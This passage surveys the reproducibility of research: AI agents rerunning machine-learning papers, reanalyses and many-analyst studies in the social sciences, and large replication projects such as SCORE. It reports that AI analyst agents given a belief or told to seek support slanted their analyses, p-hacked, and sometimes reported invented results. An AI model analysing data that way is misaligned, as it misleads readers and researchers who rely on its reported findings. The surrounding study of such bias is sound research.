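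The system could retrieve code for 87 of the 100 papers. It found 609 discrepancies in those 87, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 as medium or high in severity. Most were missing code or differences between what the paper described and what the code did. Only 8% of the papers had code that the system could find for every result it traced.

Eleven researchers checked 120 of AuditOwl's findings and judged two wrong and another ten trivial. That is a low rate of false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many errors AuditOwl missed. A discrepancy also doesn't mean that a result is wrong. A table may be accurate even if the authors left out the script that draws it.

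*ReproRepo* (2026) tested whether agents miss problems, using complaints that people had posted on GitHub after trying to run the papers' code. Without running any code, the best agent identified at least one related problem for about 90% of the papers, but it was worse at finding the problem's exact location. This is an easy target, because an agent that lists many suspected problems will probably match one.

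Other systems check only the text. 程 describes a checker built on GPT-5 that reported at least one error in 99.2% of papers from leading AI conferences and journals, with an average of 4.7 per paper. About 83% of the reported errors were real, and the checker missed about 40% of the real ones. If both figures hold across the whole set, the true average is about 6.5 errors per paper. More than half of the reported errors were in mathematics or formulas, and many were harmless. About 31% of the NeurIPS papers had an error that could change how a reader interprets the results.

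### Why reproductions fail

Missing materials are the most common obstacle to reproducing a paper, and they reveal the least about whether its results are correct. SAI found a paper with a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but the public code included neither the judge nor a script to calculate the scores. The scores may be correct, but nobody outside the team can check them.

Code that ran in 2025 may also fail for a later checker because it needs a library version that no longer installs or never existed for the checker's hardware. In the *RECLAIM* tests, five of one agent's eight installation failures on papers with full releases came from packages that had no prebuilt version for the cluster's processors. A more capable agent had the same problem with one paper and built the package from source. Such failures provide almost no evidence for or against a paper's claim.

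Withdrawn models are a worse problem, because a checker cannot get them back. Four of the ICML oral papers relied on models that their providers had taken offline. A checker can substitute another model, and Hugging Face counted a documented substitute of similar quality as a full reproduction as long as the original model was not the paper's own contribution. A result that holds with the new model is stronger evidence than a rerun would have been, because it applies to more than one model, but a failure could be due to the change of model.

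Checkers often shrink an experiment to save money. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* told agents to do this only when the real experiment was not feasible, and to label the result as a toy. Some of these tests had little connection to the paper. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena covered a paper on how reinforcement learning can lead a model to deceive. The experiment involved no training and consisted of giving Claude Haiku 4.5 five mathematics problems, of which it solved two. Even a sensible small test is ambiguous if it fails, because some effects only appear with enough data or training. For example, one participant on Hugging Face concluded that a paper's 18% figure "does not reproduce at reduced scale".

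Disagreements between a paper and its code are more informative about the paper's claim. One ICML paper's main selling point was that its method trains only 0.77% of the base model's parameters, but training the released model updated 6.31%, about eight times as many. That model may still be as accurate as the paper reported, but the efficiency claim is false for it. For seven of the 100 papers in the *RECLAIM* set, the settings published with the released model differed from those in the paper, so an agent that follows one source will not match the other.

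Finally, some claims are false. This is clearest when anyone can check the refutation without trusting the agent's competence, as with a counterexample to a theorem. Noisy measurements are rarely as conclusive. If an agent runs the right experiment and gets 76% where the paper reported 79%, the gap may be due to chance, a setting the paper left out, or an inflated score in the paper.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

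The published rates run from 9% to 100%:

| Project | Papers | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collberg and Proebsting | 402 in computer systems | The code builds | 48% |
| Raff | 255 in machine learning, 1984–2017 | New code gives the published result | 63.5% |
| Gundersen and colleagues | 22 highly cited AI studies | Full or partial reproduction | 50% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues, best agent | 34 from NeurIPS 2025 with full releases | One chosen number within a set tolerance | 41% |
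| Salunkhe and colleagues, best agent | 33 from NeurIPS 2025 without code | One chosen number within a set tolerance | 15% |
| Hugging Face challenge | 2,226 from ICML 2026 | Every claim verified | 12% |
| SAI | 92 ICML 2026 orals | More than 80% of claims | 9% |
| *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* | 4 in scientific machine learning | Every recorded target matched | 100% |

The difference between Raff's results and SAI's does not show that machine learning became less reproducible, because the two studies worked under different conditions. Raff judged for himself whether his version of a method worked, and he had no time limit. SAI checked many claims per paper within a limited budget. The last row comes from twelve runs by a coding agent that matched all 158 targets, but different runs on the same paper divided it into different targets, so the number of targets was not fixed.

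A paper with many claims is also less likely to pass in full. If each claim has an 80% chance of reproducing, independently of the others, a paper passes 80% of the time with one claim, 33% with five and 11% with ten. The real drop is smaller because claims in one paper tend to succeed or fail together. Even so, two projects that split the same papers into different numbers of claims would report different rates.

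The choice of papers matters as much. In the Hugging Face challenge, the two leading participants had 91% and 83% of their judged claims verified, according to the comment on ProCreations' post, while only half of all the papers had any verified claim. Those two may have had better agents or picked easier papers, but it is unclear from the data which.

The share of papers with public code depends on which papers are counted. It is 62% for the ICML orals, 77% for the 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues classified, and 87% for the 100 empirical NeurIPS papers that Iversen and colleagues sampled. Excluding non-empirical papers and those with inaccessible materials from the 687 raises the 77% to 86%, close to the figure from Iversen and colleagues. The ICML orals may include theoretical papers with no code to share, which would make their rate misleadingly low.

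Comparisons within one project, such as the drop from 41% to 15% in the *RECLAIM* tests, are more informative than comparisons between rows from different teams, because the checkers, the rules and the year stay the same.

### What an agent's failure shows

A failed attempt is stronger evidence against a paper when the agent usually succeeds with sound papers. Suppose 90% of papers are sound and an agent reproduces 40% of those and none of the unsound ones. After one failed attempt, the chance that the paper is sound drops only from 90% to 84%. If the agent could reproduce 90% of sound papers, one failure would lower the chance to 47%.

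Several failures are only somewhat stronger evidence than one. Four independent failures by the weaker agent would lower the chance to about 54%, but attempts on the same paper are not independent, because a missing file or a withdrawn model stops all of them.

Dong and colleagues used an agent to audit 36 papers before publication at the STAI-X 2026 conference, and measured how often a failed check pointed to something the authors needed to fix. Each paper's authors first filled in a checklist that stated, for each table and figure, which command produces it, how long it takes and how much of it an outsider can reproduce. The agent had 30 minutes for each of the 133 tables and figures, and failed to produce output for 85. In 68 of those 85, the audit found nothing for the authors to correct. Often the data were private, or the full experiment would have taken too long.

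Three of the 48 checks that ran still revealed a problem. In all, human reviewers sent authors 20 requests about ten papers. The authors supplied missing code, fixed errors or explained what the agent had misunderstood. The reviewers eventually closed all 20 requests, although in some cases they had still not seen a full reproduction.

The authors' disclosures also affected the agent's judgment. Dong and colleagues reran the audit on those ten papers three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent decided that the authors needed to act in 58% of its assessments with the completed checklists and 72% with the blank ones. Some of the extra requests were probably false alarms that a sentence from the authors would have prevented. Others may have been justified, because authors can also use a checklist to excuse gaps they should fill. The experiment doesn't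 show how many were of each kind, because nobody independently established which requests were justified.

In the *RECLAIM* tests, 58 of the 73 successful runs used the authors' main script. These runs are strong evidence that the script produces the published number, but they would repeat any data leakage in it.

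## Same data, other analysts: reproduction and robustness in the social sciences

Rerunning a published result usually takes less computation in the social sciences than in machine learning, because most papers fit statistical models to a fixed dataset and have no large model to train. Social scientists have checked hundreds of papers by hand. They have also given the same data and question to many separate analysts, which machine-learning researchers have rarely tried.

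### Rerunning the original analysis

The US defense research agency DARPA started a program called SCORE in 2019, hoping to train AI systems to predict which studies would hold up. According to The New York Times (2026), 865 researchers analyzed 3,900 papers for it, and the predictions are still unreliable. But training the systems required a large set of checked papers, and those checks are useful in themselves.

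For the reproduction part, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, sampled 600 papers published in 62 journals from 2009 to 2018. They could get the authors' data for only about 24%, and for some of the rest they rebuilt the dataset from its original sources. According to the published abstract, they assessed 143 papers and reproduced 54% precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. An approximate match could be up to 15% away from the published figures, or up to 0.05 away for a p-value. This margin is generous, because a result still counts if its test statistic shrinks by 15% and its p-value rises from 0.04 to 0.08.

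The accepted manuscript includes 145 papers and groups the results by the materials available to the checkers. The team gave fractional scores to papers with several claims, so the numbers here are rounded to whole papers.

| Available material | Papers | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83 | 75% | 88% |
| Authors' data only | 22 | 43% | 73% |
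| Original sources only | 40 | 11% | 38% |

Failures in the bottom row are weak evidence against a paper, because the checkers had to guess how the authors prepared the data. Failures in the top row are harder to excuse. Counting the papers that nobody could check as failures lowers the share that reproduced at least approximately to 17.5%.

Results reproduce more often in journals that require authors to share their materials. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) used an AI system to try to rerun 384 studies from three leading political science journals. The share that reproduced in full rose from 29.6% before the journals adopted a transparency policy to 79.8% afterward. Among the 251 studies with accessible materials, 94.4% reproduced in full, so missing files were the main obstacle.

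The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who check published work, has tested how much reproduction depends on which data the checker starts from. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that checked 64 articles published in the journal in 2024 and 2025. The teams fully reproduced 58.2% of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset. When they started from the raw data, they fully reproduced 28.4%, and 37.3% did not reproduce at all. In turning raw data into a final dataset, authors decide whom to exclude and how to construct their variables.

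Missing files explain much of this drop too, since authors had fully shared the final data for 74.6% of the articles but the raw data for only 46.3%. If the full successes all came from articles with fully shared data, the success rate among those articles was about 78% from the final data and 61% from the raw data. The remaining gap probably reflects inadequately documented cleaning steps.

The teams found a coding or reporting error in about 63% of the articles. In 40.5% of those, or about a quarter of all the articles, an error could affect the estimates, their significance or their interpretation. Three quarters of the articles had at least one preregistered study, and 84% of those departed from the plan. In 17 of these 42 cases, the authors disclosed none of the departures. Fewer than half of the plans covered data cleaning, so even authors who followed their plan exactly could often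 choose how to clean their data.

In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language-model workflow on the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles in five top journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them, or 78%. That total includes discrepancies in appendices and doesn't distinguish misprinted digits from errors that overturn the main result. Some flags may be mistakes, and the team is still revising the workflow as it learns from individual cases.

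The best guide to severity is a review of 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026, which The Economist conducted with the checking firm Refine (quoted in Cowen, 2026, *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*). AI models and a human reviewer flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. Refine reviewed papers, whereas Schwartz and colleagues reran calculations, so the 10% figure does not apply exactly to the articles they checked. It still suggests that the discrepancies in most of the 3,460 articles do not overturn their conclusions.

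Schwartz and colleagues also tested 1,908 articles by removing one unit of the data at a time. In 963 of them, this changed a published estimate by more than 100%. But an estimate close to zero can double or change sign without moving much. For example, if an estimate is 0.01 and its standard error is 0.05, a change of 100% is a fifth of a standard error.

### Different reasonable analyses

Rerunning a study's code can't show whether another sensible analysis would have given a different answer. In the best-known test of this, published in 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same dataset and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they are and nine did not, according to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). The estimated odds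 ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference, with a median of 1.31.

The split of 20 to 9 overstates the disagreement, because two nearly identical estimates can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The range of odds ratios is more worrying, because a reader who saw only one estimate could conclude that dark skin nearly triples the odds of a red card or that it slightly reduces them.

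Brain imaging analysis involves many processing steps. In 2020 Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding on gambles, and asked them to test nine hypotheses about which brain regions would respond. No two teams processed the data identically. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant effect, and for three others only about 6% did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did, so a single published study could easily have reported an effect or found none. Many teams had very similar brain maps midway through the analysis and diverged only later, and pooling the maps showed considerable agreement about which regions were active.

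Researchers might have picked these topics because the data could be analysed in unusually many ways. SCORE's robustness study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026), largely avoids this problem by using a stratified random sample of 100 studies and one claim from each. At least five analysts per study received the paper and the data, and each tested the claim in the way they thought best.

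Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion in 34% of the studies, and a majority did in 80%. If each reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree in only 22% of studies. The actual figure of 34% means that some claims hold up under almost any analysis while others are fragile.

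Effect sizes agreed less often. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% were within 0.20. All five teams came within 0.20 in 23% of the studies. (The New York Times gave this figure as 57%, which is the share of individual reanalyses.) The 0.05 band is strict, because a study that compares two groups of 100 people has a standard error of 0.14, so two estimates that differ by 0.10 are hardly in conflict.

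Experiments held up better under reanalysis than studies of existing data, probably because they leave analysts fewer choices. Larger samples did not help, which makes sense because they reduce sampling error but do not settle which analysis is right.

The new effect sizes were also smaller than the originals, with a mean of 0.49 against 0.73 and a median of 0.35 against 0.43. SCORE selected only claims with a statistically significant result, so the winner's curse predicts some shrinkage, though here the luck is in the choice of analysis instead of the sample. Aczel and colleagues point out that the reanalysts could also have been biased toward smaller effects, since scientists like to have something new to report. They may also have been drawn toward the original paper's method, having read it.

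A reanalysis uses the same data as the original study, including any chance patterns in it, so it should agree with the original result more often than a replication does. The figures fit this. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), 55% of 274 SCORE claims held up on new data.

The Institute for Replication found a similar rate in economics and political science. Its *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) covers 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code. More than 85% of the claims reproduced. An earlier draft, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024), also reported coding errors in about 25% of the studies, not counting minor problems such as missing packages.

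When the teams changed the analysis, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. The share was 78% when they changed the control variables, 64% when they changed the sample, for example by dropping outliers, and 45% when they changed how they measured the outcome. The median effect was still 99% of its original size. Many published estimates had been only just significant, so a small change could push them below the threshold. The published test statistics bunch up just above that threshold and the reanalyzed ones do not, which is strong evidence of selection for significance.

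Effects probably shrank less here than in the SCORE study because these teams had the original code and could vary one part of it, while SCORE's analysts designed their own analyses. The articles are not a random sample because most teams chose from a shortlist, though only 3.6% said they had picked a paper because they doubted it.

### Different questions or worse analyses

Analysts who disagree may have answered different questions. In the football data, a team that compares only players in the same position is asking whether referees treat two defenders differently. A team that does not adjust for position also counts any gap that arises because some positions involve more fouls, so both teams' estimates can be correct. The low robustness rate for changed outcomes in economics may have the same cause, because changing how the outcome is measured can change the question.

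Vague questions can lead analysts to estimate different quantities, and ruling this out requires fixing the exact quantity that everyone estimates. Bertran and colleagues did so with AI agents instead of people, and the estimates still ranged from negative to positive in one of their three datasets. Vague questions therefore explain only part of the spread in estimates.

Another possible explanation for the spread in results is that some analyses were bad. Aczel and colleagues found no sign that analysts' self-rated expertise was related to how often they agreed with the original. Other experts reviewed a subset of the analyses, and the claims were robust somewhat more often among analyses they rated medium than among those they rated high. In the 110 articles, teams with more coding experience found lower robustness. If incompetence caused the spread, one would expect these teams to find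 higher robustness, although they may also be better at finding real mistakes in the original.

These tests are fairly crude. Most of SCORE's analysts rated themselves near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to study, and reviewers often disagree about what counts as a serious flaw. The results suggest that skill does not explain most of the spread, but nobody has shown that all the analyses were equally good.

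The 29 football estimates all came from one dataset, so they would not have been independent pieces of evidence even if they had fully agreed. The spread between analysts is in addition to the sampling error.

### AI agents as analysts

AI agents remove two obstacles faced by human projects of this kind, which take months to organize and usually record only the final analysis, so nobody can see which others a team tried first.

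Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents real data on four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent received a short paragraph stating a belief on one side of the dispute. It was told to analyze the data rigorously, but not to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, looking at the results after each round, then chose one of the 100 models to report. There were 20 agents for each belief on each question.

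Agents with opposite beliefs reported different and often opposite findings. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views in a study of 42 teams. The agents' gap shrank but remained when Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any relation between immigration and welfare attitudes.

In the agents' logs, the two sides had almost identical results in the first round. When immigration slightly reduced support for welfare in a simple model, an agent with anti-immigration beliefs accepted the result, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added more controls. The gap between the two sides widened with each round, and again when the agents chose what to report. Gelman and Loken could only infer this process from published papers.

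An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports, and a majority of three human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. The human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly, so a pass is not strong evidence of quality, but most of the analyses looked acceptable on their own. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so anyone can commission 50 and publish only the most convenient one.

Bertran and colleagues found a smaller effect of belief alone. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, and an AI auditor rejected a third of them, some for invented results. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference, but telling it to look for supporting analyses made a large one. The share of agents that judged the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under instructions that encouraged p-hacking than under the most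 skeptical instructions. The two studies used different models and prompts, but the number of attempts may also matter, because in Miao and colleagues' experiment the beliefs had almost no effect until the agents had seen some results and could react to them.

Miao and colleagues propose using this variation to measure how extreme a published claim is. Their m-value is the probability that a reasonable analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme, which they estimate by having agents run many analyses. Among the human analyses of immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if researchers had drawn their analyses at random from the same range.

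The m-value is only as reliable as that range. Miao and colleagues varied seven kinds of choice listed in advance. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of 1,120 choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit the list they had prepared, and at least one such choice changed a conclusion. If human researchers consider options that the agents never try, an ordinary analysis can look extreme.

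### Few such experiments in machine learning

Machine-learning competitions give many teams the same data, but every team enters its own method and tries to win. To copy the football experiment, organizers would have to give 30 teams the same two methods, the same datasets and the same computing budget, and ask each team which method is better. Their answers would show how much a published comparison depends on who tuned the methods and chose the metrics.

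Researchers have come close in several ways. Nießl and colleagues reanalyzed the cancer-survival benchmark under many combinations of choices, but one team drew up the list, so it may leave out options that others would have considered. One of Bertran and colleagues' datasets came from a randomized trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI, that tested whether AI assistance changes how long programmers take. The instructions had their largest effect on this dataset, 66 points, although randomized trials leave analysts relatively few choices. But the trial measured people's working time, not the performance of two models.

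The min-p dispute is perhaps the nearest case in machine learning, because two teams drew different conclusions from the same human ratings. A proper experiment, with several teams analyzing the same data, would cost more than a social-science one if every team had to train models, but not if they reanalyzed existing scores. Agents could do that reanalysis for a few dollars per comparison.

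## Replications on new data in psychology, economics and biology

A reanalysis can't rule out a chance pattern in the original data, so psychologists, economists and biologists have repeated hundreds of published studies on new people, animals or cells. In the social sciences, about half of the replications gave a significant result in the original direction, and effects averaged about half their original size.

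### The main projects

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported replications of 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. The organizers released articles to volunteer teams in small batches, starting with the first issue of the year, which limited the teams' ability to choose results they already doubted. Each team normally repeated the last experiment in its article, used the original materials if it could get them, and registered its plan in advance.

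The replications had an average power of 92% to detect the original effects. If all 97 positive results had been true and accurately measured, about 89 would have been significant again, but only 35 (36%) were. The average correlation fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications.

Two projects that repeated studies from other journals had higher success rates. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 18 experiments from two leading economics journals, and 11 (61%) replicated (*Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, 2016). Camerer described four of the seven failures as clear and three as near misses (Retraction Watch, *More than half of top-tier economics papers are replicable, study finds*, 2016). Camerer, Dreber and colleagues then repeated 21 social science experiments with samples about five times as large as the originals (*Evaluating the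 replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, 2018). Thirteen (62%) replicated, and effects across all 21 averaged about half the original size.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested fewer findings far more thoroughly. It covered 28 classic and recent results and tested each in about half of 125 groups, which together included 15,305 participants from 36 countries. Fifteen results (54%) replicated. The estimates for each effect are precise, but the organizers picked the findings, so the 54% is weak evidence about the replication rate in psychology as a whole.

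In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers and completed 50, from 23 papers. One reason for the shortfall was poor documentation. The data needed to plan a sample size were public for only four of the 193 experiments, according to Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. In the completed replications, 42 of the 97 positive effects with numerical results (43%) were significant again in the same direction, compared with about 87% expected if the replications had been consistent with the originals.

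The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which reported in 2025, selected experiments by method rather than topic. It chose up to 60 experiments from Brazilian papers that used one of three common techniques: a cell-survival test, a measure of gene activity and a maze test of anxiety in rodents. Three laboratories were to repeat each experiment. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion, and the original effects were on average about 60% larger than the new ones.

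| Project | How it chose studies | Power or sample size | Significant in the original direction | New effect as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration, 2015 | Batches of 2008 articles from three journals | 92% on average | 35 of 97 (36%) | 49% (means) |
| Economics, 2016 | Experiments in two journals, 2011–2014 | At least 90% | 11 of 18 (61%) | 66% (mean) |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | Social-science experiments, 2010–2015 | Samples about five times larger | 13 of 21 (62%) | About 50% (mean) |
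| Many Labs 2, 2018 | The organizers' choice | Thousands of people per finding | 15 of 28 (54%) | 25% (medians) |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | High-impact papers, 2010–2012 | About 87% | 42 of 97 (43%) | 15% (median) |
| Brazil, 2025 | Experiments using three methods | Up to three laboratories each | 15% to 45%, by five criteria | About 60% |
| SCORE, 2026 | Random sample, then feasibility | 99.6% (median) | 151 of 274 claims (55%) | 40% (medians) |

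### SCORE

Besides the reproduction and robustness studies described in the previous section, DARPA's SCORE program ran the broadest set of replications. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* covers 164 papers from 54 journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. The organizers began with a random sample, but research teams then took on the studies they had the skills and money to repeat. The teams started replications of 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of those replicated, and expensive studies were less likely to be replicated.

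Reviewers, including an original author if one agreed to review, approved each plan before the team registered it. Most teams tested one claim per paper, and some tested several. The replications found a significant effect in the original direction for 55.1% of the 274 claims, or 49.3% when each paper counted once. They found a significant result with the opposite pattern for another 9.7% of papers and no significant effect for the rest.

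Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education. But only 13 education papers had a replication, and the differences between fields were no larger than chance would produce.

The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. SCORE also describes this change as an 82% drop in shared variance, which is the square of the correlation. The second figure sounds worse only because squaring magnifies the percentage drop.

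The median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 in replications that collected new data, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 in those that used existing data the original researchers had not used. The difference fits the theory if the second group of original studies had larger samples.

The median power of 99.6% is the power to detect an effect of the published size. If the true effect is 40% of that size, the same replication has only about 45% power. A failed replication in SCORE is therefore good evidence that the published effect was too large, but much weaker evidence that there is no effect.

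### Why the criteria disagree

SCORE applied 13 criteria for success, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. These six show most of the range:

| What counts as success | Papers that replicated |
|---|---|
| The original and new data together give a significant effect | 74.8% |
| The new effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 69.3% |
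| The new effect is within the range expected from both studies' sampling error | 51.2% |
| The new effect is significant in the original direction | 49.3% |
| The new data favor an effect over no effect by more than 10 to 1 | 35.5% |
| The original effect is inside the new study's 95% interval | 28.6% |

A replication can succeed by one criterion and fail by another. Suppose an original study compares two groups of 20 people and finds a difference of 0.70 standard deviations (p = 0.03), and a replication with 200 people per group finds a difference of 0.25 (p = 0.01). The replication succeeds by the usual criterion because its result is statistically significant, but it fails by the strictest one because its 95% interval, 0.05 to 0.45, excludes the original 0.70.

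If the replication had found 0.15 instead, its result would not have been significant (p = 0.13). Pooling the two studies, however, would still give an effect of 0.20 (p = 0.04), which counts as a success.

Pooling gives the highest replication rate because the combined estimate includes the original result. SCORE selected only positive claims, so the original study, along with any inflation in its result, always pulls that estimate toward success. Pooling is fair only if nobody selected the original for being significant.

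The strictest criterion is too hard to meet because it ignores the sampling error in the original estimate. With SCORE's median sample sizes of 206 for original studies and 545 for replications, about 30% of replications would fail it even if both studies measured the same effect without bias. Under these conditions, larger replications are more likely to fail because their intervals are narrower.

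Testing for significance in the new data alone is a reasonable way to judge whether an effect exists in the claimed direction, but it passes a p-value of 0.049 and fails one of 0.051, and in a huge sample it accepts an effect too small to matter. The criterion that allows for both studies' sampling error is the fairest way to judge whether the published effect size was about right, although it can almost never contradict a very imprecise original. SCORE's teams also gave their own verdicts, which matched the significance test almost perfectly.

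Replication rates in the other projects also vary with the measure used. The Open Science Collaboration's rate rises from 36% to 68% when each original study is pooled with its replication, and the rate in economics rises from 61% to between 67% and 78% under four other measures. In cancer biology, 79% of replications of positive effects went in the same direction as the original, but half would do so by chance if there were no effects.

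*A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (Villaseñor and Nax, 2026) compared 31 replication projects and found that the rates varied widely with the criterion used. It also found signs that projects report one of the measures selectively, favoring extreme values, so the replication literature may itself have a publication bias.

### What a failure means

In the best-known challenge to the 2015 psychology project, a 2016 comment in *Science*, Gilbert, King, Pettigrew and Wilson argued that the data were consistent with a high rate of reproducibility. They said that sampling error would make some replications of true effects fail, and that some of the replications differed badly from the originals. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. They also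 pointed out that 60% of the replications whose design the original authors had endorsed succeeded by an interval criterion, compared with 15% of the others.

Members of the collaboration replied in the same issue that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings but did not yet justify either. They noted that the original authors' endorsement of a replication's design may reflect how confident they were in their own result. Authors with a weak finding have more reason to object to the design.

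The sampling-error argument is weaker than the argument about design, because chance alone can't turn 89 expected successes into 35. The design argument was plausible, and later projects tested it. *Many Labs 5* retested ten of the 2015 studies whose original authors had raised concerns about the replication. Many laboratories ran both the 2015 design and a revised one that had passed peer review. On average, the revised designs gave effects about as small as the 2015 designs did.

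Others argued that the findings were real but sensitive to context. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* (2016) describes many such reactions, including a statement by the American Psychological Association about unknown factors that might have changed the results. The best test of this idea is Many Labs 2, in which Klein and colleagues found that results varied more with the effect under study than with the sample or the setting. Findings that failed to replicate usually failed across samples and settings, and it made very little difference whether people took part in a laboratory or online.

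That evidence covers short tasks that researchers can give to anyone with a computer, so it may not apply to studies of companies, schools or elections. SCORE found significant results in the opposite direction for 16 papers, which suggests that context or design matters in such studies. If the failed claims had no true effect, only about 2.5% of them, or two papers, would show such a result by chance.

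Flawed replications are a more serious possibility in laboratory biology, where a technique can take months to learn and cell lines differ between suppliers. But only a quarter of the planned cancer experiments were completed, and those may have been the easier ones to repeat. It is hard to tell which way the result is biased.

### Is half too low?

In *Is science really facing a reproducibility crisis, and do we need it to?*, Fanelli (2018) accepted that bias and false findings exist but argued that they do not distort most of the literature, vary a great deal between fields and are not getting worse. The evidence supports his claim that the problem is not getting worse. SCORE found no significant change in success rates for papers from 2009 to 2018, and Villaseñor and Nax found none across projects. This also means that a decade of reform has not yet visibly raised success rates.

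Rubin (2026) objects in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* that nobody can call a replication rate low without a target. A field that tests risky ideas should have many failed replications, and a field whose results all replicate is probably studying what it already knows. Tyner, Nosek and the rest of the SCORE team agree that the best rate is unknown, and say the real problem is overconfidence.

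Testing risky hypotheses is a good justification for low replication success rates, but not for effects that shrink in replication. Without bias, published estimates would be as likely to be too low as too high, however risky the hypotheses were. In SCORE, the effect was smaller in the replication for 80% of papers.

The acceptable rate also depends on how people use the findings. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare preclinical research to a diagnostic machine that decides which treatments go on to clinical trials. A false positive puts patients in a trial of an ineffective treatment, and a false negative leads researchers to abandon a useful drug. The cancer project provides much evidence on the first error but little on the second, because only 15 of the effects it could compare numerically were null results. Twelve of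 those 15 held up on a majority of five criteria, but null results are easy to repeat with small samples.

### Which findings fail, and who can tell

In the 2015 project, the strength of the original evidence was the best predictor of whether a result would replicate. Of the original results with p below 0.001, 63% replicated, compared with 26% of those with p between 0.02 and 0.04 and 18% of those with p above 0.04. One would expect this pattern if many results fell just under the significance threshold through luck or flexible analysis.

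The Open Science Collaboration found that larger original effects were more likely to replicate, although they also shrank more. Surprising results replicated less often, which fits Ioannidis's argument that a significant result for an unlikely hypothesis is more often false. The correlation between surprise and replication was modest (about −0.24), and it was one of many that the project tested.

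Half of the results in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology did. Studies that tested whether one factor changes the effect of another replicated 22% of the time, compared with 47% for simpler comparisons. The expertise of the original and replicating teams made little difference, which is some evidence that the failures weren't caused by unskilled replicators.

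Researchers can predict fairly well which studies will fail to replicate. Several projects ran prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, so the price serves as an estimate of the probability of replication. For the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, Camerer and colleagues found that these estimates were strongly related to the outcomes. Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled 103 forecasts from four projects, in which about half of the studies replicated, and found that the markets predicted the outcome correctly 73% of the time.

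Forecasters are better at ranking studies by how likely they are to replicate than at guessing the overall replication rate. In the six forecasting studies that Rubin collected, people expected about 63% of the findings to replicate, and about 50% did.

Automated forecasts have been worse. In an experiment from April 2023, artificial traders that had learned from 402 past replications bet on 30 SCORE claims, alone or alongside people. Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, point out that the artificial traders alone predicted success for all 30, which is no help in choosing which studies to check. Adding people helped in some fields and hurt in others, but with five claims per field those differences could easily be noise. The traders used 41 features of each paper, so the test doesn't show how well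 a current language model that reads the whole paper would do.

### How much selection explains

When journals select for significant results, effect estimates should shrink more on replication if the original studies had lower power. van Aert and van Assen (2017), in *Examining reproducibility in psychology*, cite estimates of 35% and 47% for average power in psychology, where about 95% of published results are significant. If journals published only significant results, replication estimates of real effects would average 69% of the published size at 47% power and 60% at 35% power.

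That is close to the results in economics (66%) and among the successful replications in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (about 70%). So selection alone is enough to explain why effects that replicate are smaller than published.

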